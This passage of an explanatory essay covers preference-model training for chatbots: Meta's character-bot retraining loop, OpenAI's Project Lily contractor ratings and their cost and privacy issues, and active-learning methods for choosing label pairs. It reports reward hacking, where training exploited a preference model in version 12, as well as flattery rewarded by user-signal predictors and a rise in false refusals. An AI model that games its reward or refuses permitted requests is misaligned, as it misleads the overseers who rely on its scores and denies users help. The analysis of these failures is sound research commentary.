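| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% (±0.5) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
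| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±4.0) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight releases raised both breadth and depth. In their detailed results, only six did, and both gains were statistically clear in only four of those. New features account for some of the gains. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Meta credits this with a 1.7% rise in breadth, the version's entire gain. Version 10 began sending pictures unprompted, which Meta calls the main driver of engagement in that release. Versions 11, 13 and 14 are therefore the best evidence that retraining itself works.

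Version 12 had the highest user-traffic win rate of any version but the worst result for depth, a fall of 2.9%. The fall was small and only just distinguishable from zero, but it alarmed the team because the preference model had predicted a large improvement. They attributed the mismatch to overoptimisation, in which training had pushed the policy towards replies that the preference model could not score reliably.

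On internal traffic, which comes from conversations with contractors, researchers and content specialists, the new version's win rate was only 43.7%, meaning the old version scored higher more often. Nie and colleagues say in one place that the two win rates come from two preference models, one trained on internal conversations and one on users' conversations, but elsewhere they seem to describe one model applied to two sets of prompts. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the alarm, because two separately trained models are likely to make somewhat different errors, so a policy that exploits one model's errors may score poorly on the other. Applying the same model to a second set of prompts shows only whether the gain carries over to other conversations.

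Meta had added the pairwise preference model partly to guard against reward hacking, but it failed to flag version 12, which it favoured on 66.8% of user prompts. This was presumably because Meta had trained it on much the same comparisons as the pointwise model. Bai and colleagues' split-data test had a similar weakness.

A win rate of 70% was suspicious in any case. Before the launch, annotators compared successive versions side by side. To keep the comparison fair, the software continued each conversation from a randomly chosen reply, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. Annotators chose the newer version only 50% to 52.5% of the time, while the preference model's win rates were 54% to 58%, so those win rates already exaggerated small improvements. Nie and colleagues report no human comparisons after version 7. A human comparison before the release of version 12 might have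 caught the problem without involving any users.

Meta now treats a very high win rate, or a wide gap between the two win rates, as a sign of overfitting. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and sets 65% as the limit. This limit fits the results poorly. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and did very well, although Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 all stayed within it.

The internal win rate is a better guide to which releases had a clear gain in breadth. It was lowest, at about 50% or less, for versions 8, 12 and 15, the three without a clear gain. Eight releases are far too few to establish a rule, but on this evidence a team would do better to require that a new version also win on internal traffic than to limit how much it wins on user traffic.

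### Why user signals got a minor role

Meta also records whether users write again within ten minutes of a reply, react with a heart or a thumb, or send written feedback. It trained models, mostly small ones with 8 billion parameters, to predict these signals. In a small study, the predictions for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up correlated closely with the preference model's scores. That made these two predictions tempting to use as a reward, since users supply the labels for free.

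Nie and colleagues decided against using them this way in reinforcement learning because the signals have several biases. Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and tend to wait for the final answer, so the predictor favours wordy answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The predictor therefore rewards flattery, which the researchers compare to the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT. The predictor also relies too much on how happy the user seemed in earlier turns, which is a poor guide to the quality of the latest reply.

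The last bias comes from the type of conversation. Romantic role-play, for example, has a very different ratio of positive to negative reactions from requests for pictures. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply. This does little harm when comparing replies to the same prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. It would do more harm if a developer used the scores to choose which conversations to train on.

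In the end Meta kept two predictors, one for whether the user would continue the conversation and one for whether they would give a thumbs-up, as extra scores for ranking replies in the first stage of training. This is a safer use of a flawed signal than reinforcement learning, which can keep pushing the policy towards whatever raises the predicted number of thumbs-up. With ranking, the policy only imitates the best of a few replies that a model has already written. Nie and colleagues cite the failure of version 12 as another reason for the decision, which suggests, though they do not say so, that user signals had played a larger part in training that version.

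### Does the process correct itself?

Nie and colleagues argue that the loop is self-correcting, because although a single version may get worse in some respect, good monitoring lets the next few versions fix it. Their best example is false refusals. On internal traffic, the share of replies that wrongly refused a request jumped from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5. It then fell steadily, but didn't return to its earlier level until version 10, more than three months later.

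The paper's other main example is emojis, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper describes a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, and says that changes to the annotation guidelines and training data corrected it in versions 13 to 15. In the detailed results, 15.9% of version 11's replies and 16.7% of version 12's contained an emoji, less than in any of the first eight versions. The replies with emojis may have contained more of them, which these percentages would not show. The results give no emoji figures after version 12, so readers cannot check the correction.

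The confusion may come from mislabelled figures. Nie and colleagues report a 238.5% change in emoji use, but that is exactly the rise in the share of replies containing a list, from 3.9% in version 2 to 13.2% in version 15. The 13.7% change they report for lists matches the change in average reply length. If the figures were mislabelled, the habit that rose sharply was making lists, and it persisted through the last version.

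Other measures don't support the claim either. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, the score fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14, while the original Llama model scored 86.0%. Meta may reasonably have accepted this decline, since hardly anyone needs a character to write code, but later versions did not reverse it. The version-by-version figures for positive sentiment and broken character instructions stop at version 8, so they don't show whether those improvements lasted.

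The language failures are a clearer test, because they persisted while engagement was rising. Version 13 had the largest gain in depth of any release, but in Meta's language tests it matched the user's language only 58% of the time in Spanish and 62% in Hindi. The Hindi failures were partly caused by the preference model, which favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. More training on the same scores would have reinforced the error. Meta had to find the failures in its logs, write training examples to fix them and collect extra comparisons to correct the preference model. By version 15, the match rate had risen to 98% for Spanish and 86% for Hindi.

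The chatbot also overused certain phrases. "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. A policy can copy such habits from earlier turns, as this one did with emojis. Meta wrote a program to remove repeated phrases and repair broken formatting in the training examples and prompts. Afterward, the phrases were 60% less common in live traffic.

Problems did get fixed, often quickly, but someone had to notice each one, find a way to measure it and change the data. Faults that nobody was measuring could continue through many successful A/B tests, particularly if they affected a minority of users.

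### Engagement as the goal

There is a reasonable case for optimising engagement. What makes a character good company is subjective, and an A/B test measures what people do, not what an annotator thinks they would enjoy. An A/B test showed that version 12 had failed, although both preference models had favoured it on user traffic. Optimising engagement also did not make characters less obedient to their creators. In internal tests, the share of replies that broke the creator's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

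People may use a chatbot more without being better off. One contributor to Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* argues that if companies earn more when people spend longer with AI companions, they have a dangerous incentive to make them addictive. The contributor sees real value in some companions and opposes a general ban, but proposes watching for signs of unhealthy use, with time spent as a likely key indicator. Depth is very close to that measure, so Meta's test would count a user who starts sending hundreds of messages a day as a success, even though the proposal would treat the change as a warning sign. Because depth is an average, it also can't distinguish many people chatting a little more from a few people chatting compulsively.

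Nie and colleagues list well-being among the purposes of the product but report no measure of it. The month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* suggests that engagement is a poor substitute for one. An AI that sought a relationship with people put them in a better mood than one that avoided it, but the benefit faded with repeated sessions. After a month, the researchers found no discernible difference in emotional or social health. People who had discussed emotional issues with an AI had very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics. These results don't show that Meta's characters harmed anyone, but they do mean that a seven-day test could detect the initial improvement in mood and miss most of its decline.

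Meta checked each version with automatic tests and red-teaming before release, but the published version-by-version results include only how often the chatbot refused harmless requests, not how often it complied with harmful ones. False refusals were also one of the two faults that annotators always looked for. Because so much effort went into reducing refusals, outsiders would need both figures to judge whether the chatbot had become more helpful or merely more compliant.

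Pressure for engagement may have affected Meta's safety rules. Mishra (2025), in *Engineered for Attachment*, relays a press investigation in which sources inside Meta said the company loosened its chatbots' guardrails after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the chatbots were "too boring" compared with competitors'. This account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, so it deserves caution.

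In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its characters until an updated version was ready. The announcement came a week before the company was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children, according to The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. Engagement figures would not have prompted the suspension, because a teenager who chats for hours every day raises both breadth and depth.

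## Contractors rating ChatGPT conversations: what a human label costs

Leaked material from OpenAI gives some indication of what companies pay for human labels. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media obtained instruction guides, Slack messages and real user prompts from a programme known internally as Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies.

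A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, and summarises what the user wanted. The reviewer then compares several ChatGPT replies (four, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*) and scores each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). The reviewer must also identify at least three points that meet or miss the expected behaviour, and justify the choice in writing.

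The scale records how good each reply is, which a preference pair loses. Scores of 7 and 6 produce the same pair as scores of 2 and 1, although in the second case both replies are bad. But one reviewer's 5 may be another's 6. A developer can avoid this problem by using only each reviewer's ranking of the four replies.

According to the Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the leaked material doesn't identify the model that OpenAI is training this way. It is also unclear whether the ratings train a preference model, so Project Lily may be a loop like Meta's or a very large quality check. OpenAI could use the ratings to compare versions before a release, choose replies for the next policy to imitate, or check an automatic grader.

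### What reviewers notice and what they miss

OpenAI tells reviewers to mark down sycophancy, patronising tones, too many emojis and "AI-speak", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it must not claim to have a chef's experience of cooking.

User clicks are a poor way to correct flattery, as Meta's thumbs-up predictor showed. Reviewers are instructed to look for flattery, and they aren't the ones being flattered. OpenAI has a particular reason to want this, because it withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. Reviewers also pay special attention to medical, legal and financial answers that lack sources. A worried patient might not notice a missing source and might thank the chatbot for its reassurance. Reviewers can also rate conversations in which the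 user clicked nothing.

However, the ratings reflect OpenAI's taste as much as anyone's preference. The guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that reviewers are steering ChatGPT towards more restrained, professional language. A preference model trained on these ratings would learn to apply the guide, whether or not users like the result. Overruling users is the purpose when it comes to sycophancy, because their immediate approval is misleading, but there is less reason to overrule users who like emojis.

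Accuracy is a bigger gap, because reviewers reportedly flag only obvious factual errors. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team evaluates accuracy separately. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, a reviewer who doesn't check the facts might give a 6 to a calm, orderly reply that is wrong and a 4 to a clumsy reply that is right. Training on many such scores would make the policy better at sounding reliable, and any separate accuracy checks would have to outweigh that.

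One reviewer told 404 Media that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. If reviewers are told to reward a warm opening line one month and penalise it the next, a preference model trained on both months' ratings will learn that the line hardly matters. OpenAI could record which version of the guidelines each reviewer used, then pay for new ratings where the guidelines had changed.

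### The price of a rating

One contractor in North America said that the work pays more than $50 an hour. That is the only figure here that comes from a Project Lily worker. The time per conversation is an assumption: ten minutes to read the conversation, summarise it, and score and criticise four replies. On that basis:

cost per conversation = $50 × 10/60 ≈ $8.30

Four ranked replies give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 preference pairs, at about $1.40 each.

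Counting all six pairs makes the labels look cheaper than they are, because the pairs are not independent. If a reviewer ranks A above B, B above C and C above D, the other three results follow. Four replies have 24 possible orders, while six independent choices would have 64 possible outcomes. A single mistake, such as putting the best reply last, can also make three of the six pairs wrong. Counting only the three comparisons between neighbours in the ranking doubles the price to about $2.80 each. Ties reduce the number of pairs further.

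Rating 100,000 conversations would take nearly 17,000 hours and cost about $830,000. Three hundred contractors working 20 hours a week could finish in under three weeks. The total cost depends heavily on pay. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, gives rates for other AI-training work, mostly from Mercor, which pays the Project Lily contractors. The table applies each rate to the same assumed ten minutes per conversation.

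| Hourly pay | Per conversation | Per pair | 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 (bottom of the range for simple tasks) | $2.00 | $0.33 | $200,000 |
| $31 (average AI trainer) | $5.17 | $0.86 | $517,000 |
| $50 (Project Lily, reported minimum) | $8.33 | $1.39 | $833,000 |
| $111 (average on Mercor) | $18.50 | $3.08 | $1.85 million |
| $250 (top advertised rate for doctors) | $41.67 | $6.94 | $4.17 million |

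The last row suggests one reason a company might not ask general reviewers to verify medical answers. Qualified people can cost five times as much, and they would probably need more than ten minutes to check the facts.

The client also spends more than the reviewer is paid. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. If the two figures are comparable, clients pay roughly a third more than workers receive, so an hour of work from a reviewer paid $50 an hour would cost OpenAI nearly $70. This rough estimate leaves out any fee for Crossing Hurdles, which recruits some of the reviewers.

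The expense also recurs, because preference models go out of date, and Meta's did so within about a month. Rating 100,000 conversations every month would cost $10 million a year in pay. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so this is about one cent per user a year. OpenAI can easily afford that, though many smaller developers could not. Even if each user had only one conversation a month, reviewers would read about one conversation in 9,000, so it matters a great deal which ones OpenAI chooses.

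### Human and AI labellers

An AI model could do the same task for much less. Suppose it reads 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of guidelines, conversation and replies, then writes 1,000 tokens of scores and reasons. At assumed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each conversation would cost 7.5 cents, and 100,000 would cost $7,500, less than a hundredth of the cost of human labels. Even if the model's real cost were ten times higher, human labels would cost eleven times as much.

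OpenAI strictly forbids its contractors to use AI, according to documents described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The documents come from several OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Some contractors check the others' work for repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. These reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or even the writing assistant Grammarly. Two contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Contractors have an obvious incentive to use AI anyway, because they can paste a task into a chatbot and earn eight dollars for a label that OpenAI could have produced itself for a few cents.

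Cox connects the practice with model collapse, in which models get worse through training on AI-written text. The connection is loose for ratings, because the policy does not imitate scores. Shared errors are a more direct danger. When hundreds of people make different mistakes, these partly cancel out in training, but people who all consult the same chatbot submit the same mistakes. If that chatbot is ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the model's own preferences as what look like independent human judgements.

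Individual sabotage is probably less serious. A contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. If honest reviewers pick the better reply 75% of the time and one reviewer in a hundred reverses every choice, overall accuracy falls only to 74.5%. The risk is greater when a few people do most of the work. A small group supplied most of Anthropic's 2022 data, with each member contributing about 4% of the total on average.

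Having a second contractor spend five minutes checking one conversation in five would raise the bill by 10%. Checking can also hurt honest workers. Dagens PS reports that an AI trainer complained of losing an account and $3,000 in unpaid work after being accused of cheating, which the trainer denies.

Developers can also undermine quality by trying to save money. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor for an unnamed leading AI lab says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who overran went unpaid. Cutting the time from ten minutes to five would halve the $8.30 cost, but it would encourage reviewers to skim or use a chatbot. Fast work would also be a weaker sign of cheating, since everyone would be rushing.

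A sensible compromise is to have a model label most conversations and pay people to check its labels on a test set. Nie and colleagues used three human ratings per test pair, and collecting three for each of 5,000 test conversations would cost $125,000. Adding AI labels for 100,000 training conversations would bring the total to about $132,500, compared with $958,000 if people rated the training conversations too. The saving is worthwhile only if the human test can catch the AI's errors. Reviewers would miss many of them if they flagged only obvious factual mistakes, and if contractors secretly used a chatbot, the AI's labels would be checked against another AI's judgments instead of people's.

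### Privacy and consent

Human labeling also reduces users' privacy, because strangers read their conversations. Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI first uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, particularly in short texts. It can also remove too much, which harms the labels because reviewers can't judge advice about a problem they can't see.

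Reviewers sometimes also see a summary of the user's memories, which lists what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include where they live. The summary could help a reviewer judge a personalised reply, but it can also identify someone without naming them, such as a beekeeper in a small town who is in a custody dispute. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. The guide tells reviewers to escalate tasks that contain personal information, but they have already read the information by then.

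Meta's contractors described similar problems in interviews relayed by Fortune (Smith, 2025). They reported seeing users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and said they found unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. They may not have worked on the character chats, which Meta filters before annotation, but their accounts are a reason to want evidence of how well such filters work.

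OpenAI's setting for using conversations to improve its models is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business and education accounts. Turning it off does not withdraw earlier conversations. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked whether it had explicitly told users that contractors might read their chats. After the article was published, the company pointed to a help page that mentions human review to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, though not where most people would look. OpenAI then edited its page on opting out, but the page still did not mention human readers.

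That may not satisfy European law. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient can identify them. On that reading, hiding usernames from contractors does not release OpenAI from the duty. The ruling doesn't settle whether an old help page is adequate notice. Ireland's regulator would probably lead on that question, because OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary. The Decoder also reports that, according to an EU task force, OpenAI remains responsible for complying with data-protection law even when users type personal information into their prompts.

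Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its chatbot, Claude. It said it reviews only the chats of users who have turned on a setting labelled "Help improve our AI models", and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. Reports disagree about the default, which matters because many people never change it. IBTimes Australia describes the setting as opt-in, whereas Punto Informatico writes that the review covers everyone who hasn't switched it off.

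Defaults and opt-outs also skew the sample. OpenAI's defaults leave out most business and education accounts, and people with sensitive problems may be more likely to opt out. Suppose 10% of conversations are about health, and users who have opted out account for 40% of those but only 5% of the rest. Health then makes up 6.6% of the available conversations. OpenAI could restore the share by sampling more of the remaining health conversations, as Meta does when it resamples by purpose. But if the people who opted out have more serious or embarrassing conditions, resampling can't recover their questions. Clearer notice would be fairer to users, but it could widen this gap.

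## Choosing which conversations to label

When reviewers can read only one conversation in several thousand, and each review costs about eight dollars, a developer wants every label to improve the preference model as much as possible. Choosing examples for that purpose is called active learning. It includes choosing which conversations to label and which two replies to show the labeller. Most of the research is about choosing the replies.

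### How much one label is worth

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks reply A with probability p = σ(d), where d is A's lead over B in score. If the labeller picks A, the label pushes the estimate of d up in proportion to 1 − p. If the labeller picks B, it pushes the estimate down in proportion to p. Statisticians call the average squared push the Fisher information:

information = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

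Two replies with equal scores give p = 0.5 and information of 0.25. If A scores 3 points higher, p is about 95% and the information falls to 0.045. A label on the equally scored pair therefore gives about 5.5 times as much information about the score difference.

Uncertainty sampling means labeling the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. A prediction can be near 50% because the preference model was trained on too little data of that kind, or because it was trained on plenty and people are divided. More labels help only in the first case.

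To separate the two, developers train an ensemble, a group of preference models that start from different random weights. The models' predictions converge where data is plentiful and tend to differ where it is scarce. Here is an invented example with five models and three pairs of drafts from a support desk.

| Pair of drafts | Predicted chance that the agent picks the first | Average p | p(1 − p) | Variance of the predictions |
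|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer in formal and friendly wording | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| Two remedies for a new type of booking | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| The right policy and the wrong one | 93, 94, 95, 96, 97% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

Uncertainty sampling rates the wording pair and the booking pair equally. But agents are split on the wording, and more labels would only confirm the split. For the booking pair, the 0.25 consists of 0.17 from expected disagreement among agents (the average of p(1 − p) over the five models) and 0.08 from uncertainty about p (its variance across the models). Labels can reduce the 0.08.

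Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a simulated rater from human comparisons. When it labelled the same pair twice, the two labels matched only 62% of the time on average. The average p(1 − p) was therefore 0.19, against a maximum of 0.25, so even a perfect preference model would be uncertain about many pairs. The researchers interpret the inconsistency as different raters wanting different things.

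However, disagreement within an ensemble is an imperfect measure of what a preference model has not learned. The members usually share one language model and differ only in a small scoring network on top. If the shared language model has missed a distinction, all the members will miss it and their predictions will agree.

### Four ways to pick a pair

In the baseline, random selection, the policy writes two replies and the labeller sees both. With an active rule, the policy writes more replies, often 16 or 100, and the labeller sees only the two that the rule selects.

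For every possible pair of replies, the infomax rule has each member of the ensemble predict which one the labeller will prefer, then selects the pair on which the members' predictions vary most. It would choose the booking pair above. Meta's rule for choosing training prompts also used variance, but between the scores of different replies, which does not measure the preference model's uncertainty about those scores.

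Infomax can waste labels on finding out which of two bad replies is worse. Double Thompson sampling tries to avoid this by staging a duel between likely winners:

1. Draw one member of the ensemble at random and take the reply it scores highest.
2. Draw another member at random and take its highest-scoring reply.
3. If both draws give the same reply, repeat step 2. After a fixed number of failures, take any other reply at random.

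A reply that no member ranks first will rarely appear in a duel, so most labels go to replies that might be the best.

Experimental design does without an ensemble. It represents each reply as an embedding and each pair as z, the difference between the two embeddings. The labels so far add up to an information matrix:

H = sum over labelled pairs of p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

D-optimal design picks the pair that most increases the determinant of H, which shrinks the region of plausible preference models. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* presents this as a better-grounded alternative to rules of thumb. G-optimal design instead reduces the uncertainty of the currently most uncertain pair.

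Suppose replies differ only in tone and accuracy, and the team has labelled nine even pairs that differ in tone and one that differs in accuracy. H then has 2.25 and 0.25 on its diagonal, and its determinant is 0.56. Another even pair that differs in tone would raise the determinant to 0.63, while an even pair that differs in accuracy would raise it to 1.13. A 95% pair that differs in accuracy would raise it to 0.67, so a lopsided pair can be worth more than an even one when few labelled pairs differ in the same way.

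### Large savings with simulated raters

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared random selection with several active rules. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 replies to each prompt, and each rule selected two of them. The simulated rater, built on the much larger Gemini Pro, then chose between the two. The researchers retrained the preference model after every 32 labels. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random selection achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind.

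They also tried a rule that favours high-scoring replies without measuring uncertainty. On one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two replies 57.5% of the time. Both this rule and double Thompson sampling at times produced preference models that wrongly favoured the second. Only double Thompson sampling recovered, because its ensemble still showed uncertainty about which reply was better and it kept testing the pair.

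The experiment left the policy, Gemini Nano, unchanged and used the preference model to pick the best of 100 replies. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 varied prompts. Their system updated both the preference model and the policy after every 64 labels, and used infomax with 100 ensemble members to choose among 16 replies. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000 labels, all collected on the starting model's replies.

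One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Disagreement was lowest for the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on that pair would teach the model almost nothing. Disagreement was highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. A version that updated just as often but picked two of the 16 replies at random also did much better than the conventional method. Frequent updating may also be why infomax worked better here than in 2024, because the policy writes fewer bad replies as it improves, so infomax wastes fewer labels on them.

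Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with the conventional one. I would put little weight on this projection, because it extends fitted curves to 5,000 times as many conventional labels as they tested. In both experiments, the simulated rater chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the preference models also assume, and the same rater graded the final results. Human raters follow the formula only roughly.

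### Choosing pairs with a clear winner

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of selection rules. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, replied to each of about 60,000 prompts. To vary the replies, the team randomly instructed each model to aim for helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty.

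An ensemble of small scoring networks on a frozen language model then scored each reply. The average of their scores was the estimate, and the standard deviation was the uncertainty. Training kept each network close to its own random starting point, because otherwise the networks might all have converged on the same answer and the standard deviation would have understated the uncertainty. Training also kept scores centred on zero, so that a harmless shift in one network's scale would not look like disagreement.

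A selection rule picked two of the 30 replies, a judge compared them, and the ensemble retrained on all the labels so far. The judge, another language model (Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters), scored each reply from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the reply with the higher average won. Melikidze and colleagues calculated each score by averaging the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which distinguished replies that would otherwise have tied. Letting the judge reason first made it worse, because on 88% of prompts it then put all its probability on a single score for every criterion. On a separate benchmark, the judge agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time.

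To test the finished datasets, Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each one by direct preference optimisation, and separately trained a new preference model. Each result is the gain over the untrained starting point. The policy column averages four benchmarks, for mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general preference. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for preference models as noise.

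| Rule | Replies it selects | Policy | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random replies and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model and one from a tiny one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Infomax | The pair with the most uncertain result | +0.016 | +0.297 |
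| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest winner and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS (new) | A likely winner and a likely loser | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (new) | The pair with the largest gap on an optimistic estimate | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For training a policy, the established active rules did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling found good replies, but a policy learns little from a comparison between two good replies. The new rules are designed to select pairs of replies that differ widely in quality. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labels chosen by these rules did better than one trained on 60,000 labels chosen at random or by the older active rules.

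This is consistent with the calculation that favours even pairs, because the two concern different uses of a pair. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how much a label reveals about a score difference. Direct preference optimisation makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely, which works best when the better reply is really good and the worse one really bad. In the support example, the pair in which one reply gives the right policy and the other the wrong one would be of little use for measuring preferences but good for training the policy model.

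Preference models benefited less from selection. They needed about 40,000 actively chosen labels to match the original dataset of 60,000, a third fewer. Random selection clearly beat double Thompson sampling, and infomax's lead over random selection was within the noise. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for preference models than a wide gap between the two responses. That would also explain why DeltaQwen, which uses the same two models in every comparison, did so badly. DeltaUCB still beat random selection by 0.061, probably because its optimistic estimate is higher when the gap is uncertain as well as when it is wide.

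Some simple methods performed well. DeltaQwen produced the best policies without any judging, though its lead over DRTS came from the general-preference benchmark. Without that benchmark, the average gain was 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random selection. Random selection also did well with two other training algorithms, IPO and SimPO, as long as the dataset was large.

This saves labels but not computing. The researchers generated and judged all 30 replies to every prompt in advance, about 1.8 million in total, to make the comparisons possible. A team that pays people to label might still save money overall. The bigger doubt is whether a product with one policy can find such wide gaps between replies, since 16 replies from one model differ far less than replies from models of very different sizes.

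### When random selection is just as good

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give reason to take that doubt seriously. They trained four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on pairs of the models' own replies. Their active rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's replies were least predictable, then the pairs with the widest predicted gap in quality. They used several preference models and language models, one at a time, as the judge.

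The active rule did not consistently outperform random selection, and each cycle of choosing and updating took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues argue that a modern model's own replies are varied and relevant enough for a random pair to be informative.

The rule did help with Gemma-2B, a fragile model. After training for harmlessness with random pairs, its score on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With the active rule, the score barely changed. The results with random selection varied greatly, going badly wrong in some runs and not in others. Active selection protected against a collapse, but the sturdier models needed that protection much less.

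Asghari and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily conflict with Oh and colleagues'. Asghari and colleagues kept a separate preference model with an ensemble to measure uncertainty, whereas Oh and colleagues used direct preference optimisation and relied on the policy's own probabilities. Asghari and colleagues also tried working without a preference model but couldn't get competitive results. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, with 10,000 examples per dataset, so they haven't shown that selection is useless in general. I'd still want a team to show that its rule beats random selection on its own traffic before spending money on it.

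### A guarantee on the number of labels

The experiments cannot show how many labels a given problem needs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proves a bound for a fixed pool of pairs, where the goal is to correctly predict the preferred reply in every pair with high probability.

They point out that D-optimal and G-optimal design look only at how uncertain a score difference is. If the plausible range for A's lead runs from 1 to 5, the range is wide but A wins anywhere within it. A range from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrow and leaves the winner open. The number of labels therefore depends mainly on

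ρ* = min over λ of max over z of (zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z) / (zᵀθ*)²

Here λ is the share of labels each pair receives, H(λ) is the information matrix produced by that allocation, and θ* is the true preference model. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator is the square of its true score difference. The best allocation minimizes the largest ratio.

Nobody knows θ* in advance, so the algorithm estimates it in rounds. After a warm-up, it labels pairs whose winner is still in doubt and drops those it has settled. At the end, it buys new labels for all the pairs it chose during the rounds and fits the final model on only those new labels. The proof requires this because the labels used in the final fit must have played no part in choosing the pairs. Relabeling roughly doubles the labeling cost of the main rounds.

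Zhao and Jun also prove that no method with the same reliability can do much better than the ρ* term. If no true score difference exceeds 3 points, the term is within a factor of about 2.8 of the lower limit, ignoring logarithms and constants.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Human choices must follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with scores that are a linear function of the embeddings. The team must know a lower bound on p(1 − p) for the warm-up. No pair may be an exact tie, since no number of labels could settle one. Near-ties can be settled, but they take many labels. The number needed is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p) × d²), so a lead of d = 0.1 takes about 80 times as many labels as a lead of d = 1. A product team would rarely want to pay for that many labels to learn which of two almost equally good replies is better.

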